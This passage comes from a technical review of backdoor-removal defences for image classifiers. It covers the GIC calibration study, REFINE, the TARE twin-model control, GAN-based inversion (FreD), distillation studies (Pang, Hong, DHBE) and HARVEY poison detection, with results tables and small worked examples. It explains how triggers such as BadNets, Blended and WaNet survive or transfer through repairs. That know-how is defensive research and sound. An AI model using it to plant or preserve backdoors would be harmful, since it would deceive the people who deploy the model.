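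Before any repair, a defender can roughly estimate how the reference data differ from the training data by running the suspect model on the reference images. Errors mostly between two similar classes, such as "truck" and "automobile", suggest that the datasets use different labelling rules, while errors spread over many classes suggest that the images look different.

### What mismatched images cost

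Wei and colleagues used seven attacks and poisoned 10% of the training data by default. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Input-aware, SIG, one with a smooth low-frequency pattern and one with a hidden pattern specific to each image. The seven defences were plain fine-tuning, Neural Attention Distillation, feature shift tuning, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), Wu and Wang's pruning, FT-SAM and the neural polarizer defence (NPD). FT-SAM fine-tunes the model towards weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. NPD inserts a small trained layer that filters the model's features. Each reference set was 5% of the size of the original training set, and they ran each experiment five times.

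The table gives their results for six of the defences against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with ACC before ASR.

| Method | Reserved | Brightness-changed | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.72% / 1.90% | 88.23% / 1.57% | 86.19% / 3.23% | 76.42% / 1.67% |
| FT-SAM | 90.20% / 1.22% | 89.72% / 1.58% | 87.82% / 0.83% | 79.66% / 0.80% |
| Feature shift tuning | 86.53% / 0.23% | 86.31% / 0.53% | 85.04% / 0.29% | 77.55% / 0.29% |
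| SAU | 86.79% / 0.68% | 87.58% / 1.73% | 88.50% / 0.42% | 79.87% / 0.78% |
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 89.03% / 1.28% | 86.91% / 0.28% | 88.44% / 0.46% | 82.74% / 0.00% |
| NPD | 87.85% / 0.20% | 87.58% / 0.38% | 87.30% / 1.00% | 84.33% / 0.11% |

Every method lost accuracy when external images replaced the reserved ones, from 3.5 points for NPD to 12.3 for plain fine-tuning, but the ASR always stayed below 2%. This makes sense for fine-tuning, because any images without the link between trigger and target class are enough to weaken it. To preserve accuracy, the images must also exercise the features the model uses on CIFAR-10, and shrunken ImageNet photographs exercise somewhat different ones.

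Wei and colleagues conclude that methods that change little of the model, such as pruning and NPD, are slightly less sensitive to the source of the data. The difference was small for pruning, which lost 6.3 points with external images, compared with 6.9 for SAU.

Milder mismatches did much less damage. Brightness changes lowered ACC by less than half a point for most methods, which may be random variation between runs. SAU had a higher ACC with synthetic images than with reserved ones, so a mismatch does not always reduce accuracy. The only ASR above 2% in the table was 3.23%, after plain fine-tuning on synthetic images. That model had an ACC of 86.19%, so if its errors were evenly spread, it would assign about 1.5% of triggered images to the target class even without a backdoor. At most a small part of the backdoor therefore remained.

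The ASR of 0.00% for pruning with external images is suspiciously low. At an ACC of 82.74%, the model should misclassify about 1.9% of the triggered images as the target class, "airplane", through ordinary errors. As with ULRL on Tiny ImageNet, the repaired model may have almost stopped predicting the target class, which would also explain some of the fall in ACC.

BadNets is easy to remove, so a low ASR against it is weak evidence that mismatched data are safe to use. Wei and colleagues also tested FT-SAM with external images against other attacks. The ASR was 1.60% or less for Input-aware, SIG and WaNet, and 3.32% for the low-frequency attack, but 10.07% for Blended. The model's ACC after the Blended repair was 80.45%, so ordinary errors would produce an ASR of only about 2.2%, and part of the backdoor probably survived. We can't tell from this result whether the external images were responsible,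 because FT-SAM might leave as much of the backdoor in place with any reference data.

External images also hide their own cost from the defender. Wei and colleagues measured ACC on CIFAR-10 test images. A defender who has only external images would have to measure it on those, and fine-tuning adapts the model to exactly that kind of image. The measured accuracy could rise while the accuracy on the original kind of input falls by 12 points. Keeping some external images out of the repair for testing does not help, because they come from the same source. (Inputs in use may differ from both collections, which is a separate problem.)

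### Why images from the training set can leave the backdoor in place

Seen images gave the highest ACC with every defence that Wei and colleagues tested. But plain fine-tuning on seen images did not remove the Blended backdoor well, and unseen images worked better. For attacks that seen images already removed well, switching to unseen ones sometimes lowered the ASR further and sometimes raised it.

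Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen data push the weights further from their backdoored starting point, and they cite two earlier studies in which large changes to the weights helped removal. A likely mechanism is that familiar images leave little to correct, which Wu, Chen and colleagues suggested as the reason for the failures of fine-tuning in BackdoorBench. If the model gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.999, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is −0.001. For an unfamiliar image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.7, the derivative is −0.3, which is 300 times as large in magnitude.

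Other results fit this account. Wu and Wang weakened the Blended backdoor much further by doubling the fine-tuning learning rate while using the same reference images. In *REFINE*, fine-tuning a BadNets model raised its ACC from 91.18% to 91.89% but reduced its ASR only from 100% to 91.67%. The fine-tuning was apparently too gentle to change the model's behaviour much on either clean or triggered images.

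This evidence does not prove that moving the weights farther removes the backdoor. Unseen images may also contain features that compete with the trigger, and these features, rather than the larger loss, may remove the backdoor. To test this, an experimenter could measure the distance ‖θ − θ_b‖ between the repaired and backdoored weights for each kind of reference data, then raise the learning rate on seen images until the distance matched that for unseen images. If the ASR also matched, the content of the images would not matter. The experimenter could also fine-tune on external images while keeping the weights close to θ_b. A low ASR in that case would count against the distance explanation.

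Reserved images offer another check, since the model has not seen them but they come from the same distribution as the training data. If they removed Blended about as well as external images, this would suggest that external images work because they are unseen rather than because their distribution differs. The defender would then have no reason to accept the loss of accuracy that external images cause.

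### Guided Input Calibration

Wei and colleagues propose to adjust mismatched images before using them. Their method, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), needs no clean image from the original training set, because it uses the backdoored model as a guide. That model classifies ordinary clean images well, so images on which it gives the correct label confidently should resemble its training data. GIC looks for a transformation g that solves

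minimise over g: Σ ℓ(f(g(x_i)), y_i), subject to ‖g(x_i) − x_i‖ ≤ δ,

where x_i are the reference images, y_i their labels, f the backdoored model and ℓ the classification loss. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to increase the loss, and GIC changes it slightly to decrease the loss. In the experiments, g adds a separate pattern ε_i to each image. The optimiser starts from ε_i = 0, takes 100 steps and may change no colour value by more than 0.1. The defender then runs any of the usual repairs on the adjusted images, with the original labels.

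GIC raised the ACC of all six methods in the BadNets comparison. With external images, it raised plain fine-tuning by 8.64 points to 85.06% and FT-SAM by 7.33 points. Across the six methods, GIC recovered between half and three quarters of the accuracy lost by switching from reserved to external images. The next table gives the results for FT-SAM with external images.

| Attack | Without GIC: ACC / ASR | With GIC: ACC / ASR |
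|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79.66% / 0.80% | 86.99% / 1.31% |
| Blended | 80.45% / 10.07% | 88.71% / 10.47% |
| Input-aware | 85.13% / 1.58% | 90.54% / 1.36% |
| SIG | 80.87% / 0.63% | 85.13% / 1.33% |
| Low-frequency | 82.36% / 3.32% | 89.77% / 3.53% |
| WaNet | 83.64% / 1.60% | 89.72% / 1.79% |

Synthetic images gave similar results on the other two datasets. On GTSRB, FT-SAM's ACC after BadNets rose from 90.08% to 96.62%. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 15.39% to 39.62%, a large gain but still well short of a usable repair.

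The gain in accuracy can come with a higher ASR. In the BadNets comparison, the ASR rose in all 12 cases with FT-SAM, feature shift tuning and SAU, though always by less than one percentage point. With plain fine-tuning, the ASR fell for every kind of data. Wei and colleagues explain the increases with the same argument as before, that calibration removes some of the shift that helped to dislodge the backdoor. The changes for BadNets are too small to support much of a conclusion, because every ASR with GIC stays below 2% and ordinary errors could account for most of that.

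The Blended result is more informative. Its ASR barely changed, but the calibrated model makes far fewer ordinary errors, which would now account for only about 1.3% of triggered images. The part of the ASR that ordinary errors don't explain therefore grew from about 8 to 9 percentage points, a small increase given that calibration recovered eight points of ACC. If shift were the main reason this backdoor was removed, undoing much of that shift should have had a larger effect, at least with FT-SAM.

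GIC may also work partly by weakening the repair. It raised ACC by 0.08 to 1.13 points even with reserved images, which already matched the training data. Calibration reduces the loss on every image, so fine-tuning has less to correct and changes the model less. Comparing GIC with fine-tuning on uncalibrated external images at a lower learning rate would show how much of its gain comes from the weaker repair.

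The same effect limits how well GIC can handle reference data labelled under different rules. If a pickup is labelled "truck", GIC adjusts the pixels until the model predicts "truck" with high confidence. The label still conflicts with the original rules, but the conflict no longer produces a large loss.

### Calibration towards the trigger

Using the backdoored model to guide changes to reference images is risky because it responds to the trigger as well as to real features. If the target class is "airplane" and the reference image shows an airplane, adding a trigger-like pattern is an efficient way to make the model more confident in the correct label. Fine-tuning on that image would then pair the pattern with the attacker's label.

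The earlier example with weights w = (1, 5) illustrates this. Its reference points are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and the second coordinate stands for the trigger. Suppose GIC may change each coordinate by up to 0.1. The best change moves the first point to (1.1, 0.1) and raises its score from 1 to 1.6. The trigger coordinate contributes 0.5 of that 0.6 increase because the model is most sensitive to it. The second point moves to (−1.1, −0.1) in the same way.

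Plain fine-tuning on the original points leaves the trigger weight at exactly 5. On the calibrated points, one step of gradient descent with step size 1 raises it to about 5.02. The increase is small, and the weight on the real feature grows more, from 1 to about 1.18. But fine-tuning on the calibrated points strengthens the connection the defender wants to remove.

Wei and colleagues anticipate this problem and limit the size of the change to keep GIC from producing trigger patterns. They report that the transformed images do not look like poisoned ones, even for attacks that change images only slightly. The limit excludes a white square on a dark background, but the whole of a Blended trigger at 10% strength, the setting in *REFINE*, fits within it. That trigger turns each colour value x into 0.9x + 0.1k, where k is the value in the overlaid picture, so no value changes by more than 0.1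 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An experimenter could test for the effect directly by adding the patterns that GIC adds to images of airplanes to images of dogs. If the backdoored model then labelled many dogs "airplane", and a clean model calibrated in the same way labelled far fewer as "airplane", GIC would have recovered part of the trigger.

### What the distance bound guarantees

Wei and colleagues support GIC with a theorem that bounds how far a calibrated image can be from a training image in the model's feature space. They consider a classifier with two classes, features φ(x) of norm at most M, and a final layer with weights W. The model's confidence in class 1 is

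p = σ(W · φ(x)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Let u be the features of the calibrated image and v those of a training image x′ in which the model has the same confidence p. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Equal confidence means equal scores, so W · u = W · v = s, with s = ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Adding the two scores gives W · (u + v) = 2s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 2|s| ≤ ‖W‖ ‖u + v‖, so ‖u + v‖² ≥ 4s²/‖W‖².
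3. The parallelogram identity gives ‖u − v‖² = 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖² − ‖u + v‖². Since neither norm exceeds M, ‖u − v‖² ≤ 4M² − 4s²/‖W‖².

Higher confidence makes s larger and the permitted distance smaller, which is the argument for calibrating. But the bound is still loose at 99% confidence. With M = 10, ‖W‖ = 1 and p = 0.99, s is ln 99, or about 4.6, so the squared distance is at most 400 − 84.5 = 315.5 and the distance is at most 17.8. Two feature vectors of norm 10 can never be more than 20 apart, so 99% confidence excludes only the top ninth of the range. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 10 would require a confidence of about 99.98%.

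No proof could tighten the bound under the same assumptions, because confidence determines only the component of the features along W. If the feature space has a second dimension, the two vectors can share that component but have opposite components perpendicular to W, which puts them exactly 17.8 apart.

The theorem also applies to poisoned training images. The proof uses only the confidence and the norm of x′, so x′ can be an image of a dog with the trigger and the label "airplane", provided the model is as confident about it as about the calibrated airplane. A backdoored model is usually very confident about such images, so the bound does not rule out calibration towards the trigger.

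The evidence for GIC is experimental. Wei and colleagues reported gains in accuracy, and they also plotted the features of external images using t-SNE, which showed the features much closer to those of seen images after calibration than before. The plot is only supporting evidence, because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully when it reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that GIC needs reference data with some similarity to the original data.

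### A test with the model's own labels

The results in *REFINE* look much better at first sight. The paper tests a defence on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. The defence used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but a different distribution, and reduced ACC from 91.18% to 88.39% and ASR from 100% to 1.40%. Another test with the same starting figures, presumably using matching data, gave 90.50% and 1.05%. The mismatch thus lowered ACC by about two points, compared with 12 for plain fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

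However, REFINE leaves the backdoored weights unchanged instead of unlearning the backdoor. It trains a second network that rewrites every input before the model receives it. It also reassigns the model's output labels so that, for example, the output for "cat" stands for "ship". The second network has to learn to produce images that fit the new labels, and this disrupts the trigger along with the original features. The backdoor works again if someone uses the model without the second network and the new labels.

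REFINE labels its unlabelled images with the backdoored model's own predictions. The researchers credit these labels for the good result with CINIC-10. A pickup that the model calls "automobile" keeps that label, so differences in labelling rules between datasets cannot do any harm. Plain fine-tuning on external images with the model's own labels would test whether the same idea helps unlearning. It might also fail, as fine-tuning on images the model has already seen does, because a model has little to learn from its own predictions.

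The amount of data also differed, and REFINE's ACC depends heavily on it. In a separate test, REFINE's ACC was 91.20% with all of CIFAR-10 as matching data and 83.93% with 20% of it. A large mismatched set therefore worked better for this defence than a smaller matching one. Wei and colleagues' defender had only 2,500 images. CINIC-10 is also a mild test of mismatch, because it combines CIFAR-10's images with downsized ImageNet photographs. Unless the researchers left out the CIFAR-10 images, their defender had some matching data.

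### Separating the cost of removal from other losses

Accuracy lost during a repair may not be due to removing the backdoor, since fine-tuning on external images might damage a clean model just as much. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) propose training a second model as a control, with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, then applying the same defence and measuring how much accuracy it loses. They call the second model a never-poisoned twin and its loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning ratio of zero, so most of their twins are trained with ten poisoned images. They accept a twin only if its ASR is below 5%.

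The cost that papers usually report then splits into two parts:

reported cost = tare + interaction.

The interaction is how much more accuracy the poisoned model loses than its twin. The table gives averages, in percentage points, over 11 runs of BadNets on CIFAR-10. The interaction figures come from the paper, and the reported cost is the sum of the other two columns.

| Method | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
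|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

SAU and I-BAU harm the twin more than they harm the backdoored model, although the twin had no working backdoor to remove. Fine-pruning appears to improve the backdoored model slightly but harms the twin. The reported performance loss is therefore a poor measure of how much removing a backdoor harms a model.

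The interaction does not measure it either. The backdoored models started with an ACC about two points lower than their twins, and some defences bring any model to roughly the same final accuracy. Such a defence reduces accuracy less in a model that starts lower, whether or not that model has a backdoor. Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell from the data how much of the difference comes from removal, and they do not correct the published figures.

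Fine-tuning can appear to raise a model's accuracy instead of lowering it if the model was undertrained. Training normally reduces the learning rate towards the end, which improves accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench's settings for three attacks, including WaNet and Input-aware, schedule the first reduction for epoch 100 of a run that lasts 100 epochs. The reduction therefore never happens, and the models are undertrained before fine-tuning, which then supplies some of the missing training.

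To test this, the researchers changed only the schedule. On WaNet twins, three defences based on fine-tuning had raised ACC by an average of 1.84 points, but with a working schedule they lowered it by 0.78. On BadNets twins, the reverse change turned an average loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. BackdoorBench's combined score hides such gains because it counts any rise in ACC as zero. These gains have also misled readers. CGD, one defence, had a reported ACC gain of 3.4% over the undefended WaNet model. When Xu and colleagues reran it, it also raised the ACC of a never-poisoned twin by 2.43 points. Once they had corrected the schedule, it lowered the twin's ACC by 0.41 points.

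Wei and colleagues also worked with BackdoorBench, so differences in ACC between their attacks may partly reflect these settings. Their main comparison is safer. They repaired the same kind of backdoored model with reserved and with external images, so its starting accuracy cancels out:

cost(external) − cost(reserved) = [tare(external) − tare(reserved)] + [interaction(external) − interaction(reserved)].

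For plain fine-tuning against BadNets, the left side is 12.3 points. The first bracket is the damage that external images would do to any model, and the second is the extra damage that depends on the poison. Xu and colleagues' main experiment changed the training schedule, not the source of the clean data. In a side test, they varied the amount of clean data. The amount alone can matter a great deal, since a clean model lost 3.79 points after fine-pruning with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it.

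The twin lost only 0.13 points when fine-tuned with matching data, so fine-tuning itself does little harm, and the external images probably caused most of the loss. Repairing a never-poisoned twin with the same external images would confirm this. Xu and colleagues show that another clean model trained by the same recipe can stand in for an exact twin. The average error is 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, Neural Attention Distillation, fine-pruning and SAU, which is small enough for the test to explain a 12-point difference.

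## Removing backdoors without matching clean data

A defender who has no images like the model's training data can try to reconstruct some from the model. They can also train a new model to imitate the suspect one on unrelated images. If they have the poisoned training set, they can look for the clean samples in it. These approaches rely instead on assumptions about public data, the trigger or the way models learn poisoned samples.

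### Reconstructing samples from the model

Model inversion searches for an input that a model confidently assigns to a chosen class. Privacy researchers study it as an attack because the result can resemble the training data. The simplest version adjusts the pixels of a random image until the model is confident. DeepInspect removes backdoors with images made this way, but the search tends to produce noise on colour photographs.

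Later versions use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to keep the images realistic. A GAN has a generator G, which turns a random vector z into an image, and a discriminator D, which scores how real an image looks. The defender trains both on public images and then searches over z instead of over pixels:

minimise over z: L(f(G(z)), y) − D(G(z)).

The first term favours images that the suspect model f assigns to class y, and the second favours realistic ones.

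In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) found that realistic images can be poor reference data for repairing a backdoored traffic-sign model. A stronger generator reconstructed signs that looked almost perfect, but after repair with I-BAU, the average attack success rate (ASR) was more than ten times as high as with real images. The researchers attribute this to two kinds of instability.

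I-BAU can miss the trigger if the model is unstable under small changes to the image. When adding the same faint pattern to every reconstructed image is enough to change the model's answers, the search can stop at that pattern. The patterns I-BAU found had an average norm of 41.4 on real images, 32.2 on ordinary GAN reconstructions and 35.7 on the realistic ones.

The other is instability under small changes to the weights. Training stops when the loss on the training images is near a minimum, so those images give gradients close to zero. The gradient norm was at most 0.001 for 90% of the real images, but it was often larger for reconstructed ones. Fine-tuning on images with larger gradients changes the weights more and reduces accuracy.

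Chen and colleagues therefore add two terms to the search, in a method called FreD:

L_dp = −cos(f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ)),

L_mp = ‖∇_θ L(f(G(z)), y)‖₁.

L_dp is low when adding a pattern δ hardly changes the model's output. L_mp is low when the image produces a small gradient with respect to the weights θ. The search alternates between adjusting δ to disrupt the output as much as possible across a whole batch of images and adjusting the images to reduce that disruption.

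On a face-recognition model with a Trojan watermark, repair using ordinary GAN reconstruction gave an accuracy of 70.52% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 26.06%. Adding L_dp alone cut the ASR to 1.63% but left accuracy almost unchanged. Adding both L_dp and L_mp gave an accuracy of 83.53% and an ASR of 2.88%. In another test, L_mp without L_dp kept accuracy at 94% or more but left an ASR of 37% to 49%. Fine-tuning on images from the training set, which also give small gradients, had a similar result.

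In principle, L_dp could make the images so stable that they resist every pattern that changes the model's output, including the real trigger, which I-BAU would then miss. The measurements show no sign of this. FreD's images led to patterns with a norm of 39.2, still slightly below that of patterns from real images, and the ASR kept falling as the weight on L_dp rose.

### I-BAU on reconstructed and real images

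The next table compares I-BAU's results across four kinds of reference data. Each cell gives the mean ACC and ASR, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results for individual attacks. PubFig is a set of celebrity photographs. The first three rows use 40 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other datasets.

| Reference data | CIFAR-10, 9 attacks | GTSRB, 8 attacks | PubFig, 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
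| Real training images | 85.0% / 7.1% | 96.6% / 4.5% | 86.0% / 17.0% |
| FreD reconstructions | 81.0% / 6.1% | 93.0% / 7.1% | 81.7% / 20.3% |
| Ordinary GAN reconstructions | 79.1% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 21.9% | 80.0% / 32.7% |
| The public images used to train the GAN | 48.0% / 15.8% | 63.2% / 32.0% | 4.7% / 3.4% |

On average, FreD's images gave an ASR close to that of real images but lowered ACC by about four more points. Its results against the Blended attack were weaker. On GTSRB, FreD left an ASR of 22%, compared with 8% for real images. On PubFig it left 52%, but real images also left 44%, so the reconstruction was probably not the main cause of the high ASR there.

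Public images may still be useful despite the poor results in the last row. The suspect model labeled them, and some classes received few images or none. Inversion avoids this problem because the defender chooses the class before searching for an image.

Reconstructed images can also supplement a very small clean set. For an Input-aware backdoor on CIFAR-10, using one real image per class gave an accuracy of 52% and an attack success rate of 18%. Adding 20 reconstructed images per class raised accuracy to 85% and lowered the attack success rate to 1%, slightly better than using 20 real images per class.

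### Whether the reconstructions contain the trigger

Inversion for the target class could recover the trigger, because adding the trigger makes the model more confident in that class. Retraining on the reconstructed images would then pair the trigger with the attacker's label. To check for this, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise triggers and ran it on 100 reconstructed images per class for several attacks on GTSRB, but it found no triggers. It still found none after they tried to move the reconstructed images towards their triggered versions.

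The generator probably explains this result, because it was trained on clean road signs and cannot easily produce a pattern that none of them contained. Poisoning 1% or 2% of the GAN's own training data made no difference, and even with 50% poisoned, the classifier found triggers in only 2% of the reconstructions.

The paper also gives a proof that a GAN able to draw triggered images cannot be at equilibrium, the point at which neither the generator nor the discriminator can improve. But the proof still allows such a GAN to be extremely close to equilibrium. If z has 100 values and a norm of at most 10, and the generator's output changes no faster than z does, the paper's formula allows the GAN to be within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰² of equilibrium. Real training does not come that close, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

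Neither argument applies to a trigger that occurs naturally in the public images. A GAN trained on ordinary photographs can generate the green car that triggers the semantic backdoor.

FreD still needs enough clean public images of the same general kind to train a GAN. In a test with one Input-aware backdoor on CIFAR-10, FreD reached an ACC of 89% and an ASR of 2% with a GAN trained on Tiny ImageNet, 87% and 1% with one trained on CIFAR-10 itself, and 80% and 24% with one trained on Caltech-256. Caltech-256 gave the worst result even though, by Chen and colleagues' measure, it is closer to CIFAR-10 than Tiny ImageNet is. They suggest that its 30,609 images were too few to train the GAN well.

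### Distillation on unrelated images

In knowledge distillation, a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing model, the teacher. The defender does not need labels because the student trains on these probabilities instead. If the images used for distillation contain no trigger, they do not activate the teacher's backdoor, and the student may learn only the normal task.

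Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, use a student with the same structure as the teacher. They copy the teacher's weights and replace about a fifth of them with random values, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in the last blocks. Without this step, the student would already match the teacher and training would change nothing. Their visualisations suggest that randomising later layers disrupts the backdoor while keeping much of the information needed to separate the classes. The student then minimises

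KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

on the unlabelled images.

The experiments covered six attacks on CIFAR-10, with 14 backdoored models per attack. Before distillation, the models averaged 92.74% accuracy (ACC) and a 97.18% attack success rate (ASR). The table gives the results after distillation on four sets of images. The varied ImageNet set has 20,000 images from 1,000 classes, and the other three have 2,500 each.

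| Images | Mean ACC | Mean ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unlabelled | 91.59% | 3.74% | 9.86% (WaNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.06% | 15.32% | 61.75% (Blended) |
| Varied ImageNet set | 91.99% | 9.71% | 22.60% (WaNet) |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 82.59% | 17.99% | 83.89% (WaNet) |

Using Tiny ImageNet reduced ACC by less than two points, although many of its classes do not exist in CIFAR-10. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, plain fine-tuning on external images of CIFAR-10's classes reduced ACC by 12 points. The teacher's probabilities probably explain much of the difference, because the student can learn from them how the teacher responds to an unfamiliar object without forcing the object into one class. When Pang and colleagues kept only the teacher's most probable class as a label, ACC with Tiny ImageNet fell to 88.77%.

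Using more unrelated images did not always help. As the number of Tiny ImageNet images grew, the attack success rate (ASR) rose for the Blended, SIG and WaNet attacks. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of the images contain faint noise similar to these attacks' triggers. When they held the total at 2,000 images, drawing them from more classes tended to lower the ASR.

### When the student learns the backdoor

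The earlier linear model shows how a student can learn a backdoor from images that do not contain the full trigger. The teacher has weights (1, 5), and the second coordinate represents the trigger. Suppose the defender resets the student's second weight to zero, giving weights (1, 0). The two models agree on the clean points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so distillation on those points does not change the student. An unrelated input such as (0, 0.2) gets a score of 1 from the teacher and 0 from the student. For the student to match the teacher on all three points, its second weight must return to 5.

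Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, observed such transfers in CIFAR-10 models with ten kinds of backdoor. After distillation on 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images, no backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) above 17.8% in the student. They also tried three methods that use no CIFAR-10 images. ZSKT and CMI generate synthetic images, and the third method cuts patches from a single large photograph. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten backdoors had an ASR above 90% in the student.

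The search for synthetic images can lead to the trigger. ZSKT trains a generator to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree, so that the student trains on what it has not yet learned. A student without the backdoor disagrees strongly with a backdoored teacher on triggered images, so the generator's training favors such images. CMI adds terms that improve the images' appearance, but its student still had an ASR of 99.0% for the Trojan watermark.

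With patches from a photograph, which the teacher has no part in making, the student's ASR was still 100% for the Trojan watermark and 99.6% for a BadNets trigger with a grid pattern. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's output probabilities can pass on a backdoor without any triggered image, as in the linear example.

### Explaining the conflicting results

The two studies' results conflict most clearly on BadNets. Although the experiments differed in several ways, distillation on Tiny ImageNet reduced the ASR to 4.47% in one study, while distillation on patches left it at 99.6% in the other.

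| | Pang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Same network as the teacher, about 80% of weights copied | Narrower network that cannot copy the teacher's weights directly |
| Inputs without CIFAR-10 images | Varied natural images or traffic signs | Generated images, or patches of one photograph |
| Length of training | 100 epochs | 200 to 500 epochs |
| Attacks | Six, including WaNet and Input-aware | Ten, including three Trojan triggers |

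The type of input is a likely cause. Natural photographs of many objects contain plenty of ordinary features for the student to learn. Patches of one photograph have less varied content, so local textures may matter more, and some may partly activate the trigger's features. Hong and colleagues suggest something similar about the Trojan watermark, which resembles noise that image augmentation might produce by chance.

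Copying weights should preserve more of the backdoor at the start, so it cannot directly explain the lower ASR. It may help indirectly by shortening training. A student with copied weights already classifies most images correctly and needs only modest corrections. A new student must learn every feature from the teacher's answers, which takes longer and gives it more time to learn the trigger's features too.

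Training both kinds of student on both kinds of image for the same number of steps could separate these causes. If only the patches transferred BadNets, the choice of images would be the cause. If the new student learned the backdoor even from varied photographs, the copied weights would matter more.

The studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Pang and colleagues' student models also kept much of the Blended backdoor after training on Tiny ImageNet and most of the WaNet backdoor after training on traffic signs. In both studies, the most reliable results came from unlabelled images that matched the training data. The evidence that distillation works without labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works without matching images.

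Hong and colleagues also propose a defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD). It shuffles the internal channels in the teacher's last layers, which usually destroys normal predictions but may leave intact a backdoor that relies on a few strong channels. If the teacher gives an image the same label before and after shuffling, ABD treats it as suspicious and reduces its influence. ABD can also search for a shared pattern that changes the student's outputs and train against it, much as I-BAU does.

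With photograph patches, ABD reduced the attack success rate of the BadNets grid from 99.6% to 14.5% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It reduced the attack success rate of the Trojan watermark from 100% to 21.8%, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 62.3%. Without clean images, the defender has little evidence about which features the normal task needs.

### Restricting the student in DHBE

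Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, accept that distillation can transfer the backdoor and train against it at the same time. Their student S starts as an exact copy of the teacher T and minimises

E‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁ + λ E‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁.

The first term trains the student to imitate the teacher. The second trains the student to give nearly the same output with or without a small patch p, which discourages sensitivity to triggers. One generator produces images x on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ, and another produces patches p that change the student's output as much as possible. Training alternates between the student and the generators, and the defender supplies no images.

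The two terms compete. In the linear example, suppose the patch adds 1 to the trigger coordinate and λ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. The second term lowers the student's trigger weight only if that coordinate has an average size below 0.1 in the generated images. Otherwise, the term for imitating the teacher outweighs it and the backdoor remains. The method therefore works best when the image generator rarely produces anything like the trigger.

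On nine CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, DHBE reduced the mean ASR from 87.31% to 1.59%, while ACC fell only from 94.95% to 94.27%. Plain fine-tuning with 2,000 clean images gave an ASR of 14.31% and an ACC of 90.57%. Yan and colleagues also tested many triggers using distillation without the restriction. The student models still had an average ASR of 50%, and up to 98% for some triggers, which supports Hong and colleagues' warning.

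DHBE relies on the trigger being small. Yan and colleagues measure a trigger's size by adding up the changes it makes to all colour values. They estimate that the two closest CIFAR-10 classes, cats and dogs, are 283 apart on this scale. A 5 × 5 patch changes 75 values by at most 1 each, for a total of at most 75, so the student can ignore such patches and still tell the classes apart.

A faint pattern over the whole image fits this assumption less well. At 10% strength, a Blended trigger can change each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 0.1, for a total of up to 307. The patch generator, set to 5 × 5 in the main experiments, could not produce such a pattern. WaNet also fits poorly because it moves pixels instead of adding a patch. The strong results are therefore evidence about patch triggers, and do not show that DHBE can remove every kind of unknown trigger.

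Removing a backdoor can also reduce accuracy more on harder datasets. With a 5 × 5 trigger on Mini-ImageNet, ACC fell from 68.51% to 64.29%. A trigger-search method that was given the target class and 1,000 clean images kept ACC at 68.31%.

### Using the poisoned training set

A defender who holds the training set can train a replacement model on the clean samples instead of repairing the suspect one, but it is difficult to identify those samples without a clean example to start from. *Meta-Sift* searches directly for a clean subset. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) first train a model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible, then use it to recognise poisoned samples. They argue that this is easier than searching for clean samples directly, because a model usually learns a trigger more quickly than the features of ordinary objects.

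Their method, HARVEY, scores each sample with the reverse cross-entropy loss

L_RCE = C · (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label and C is a constant. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, but this loss stays between 0 and C. A threshold of C/2 corresponds to p = 0.5, so the defender does not have to tune it for each attack.

HARVEY has four stages:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the samples with the lowest loss as suspected poison and the rest as probably clean.
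2. Train a new model on the suspected half, and use gradient ascent to make it forget the probably clean samples. Split the whole dataset again at C/2, and take the half of the suspected samples with the lowest loss for the next round. Repeat.
3. Use the reference model from the first round to check the suspected samples again and recover clean ones. This step is necessary because the final reference model also assigns a low loss to most clean images of the target class.
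4. Train the replacement model on all the samples judged clean.

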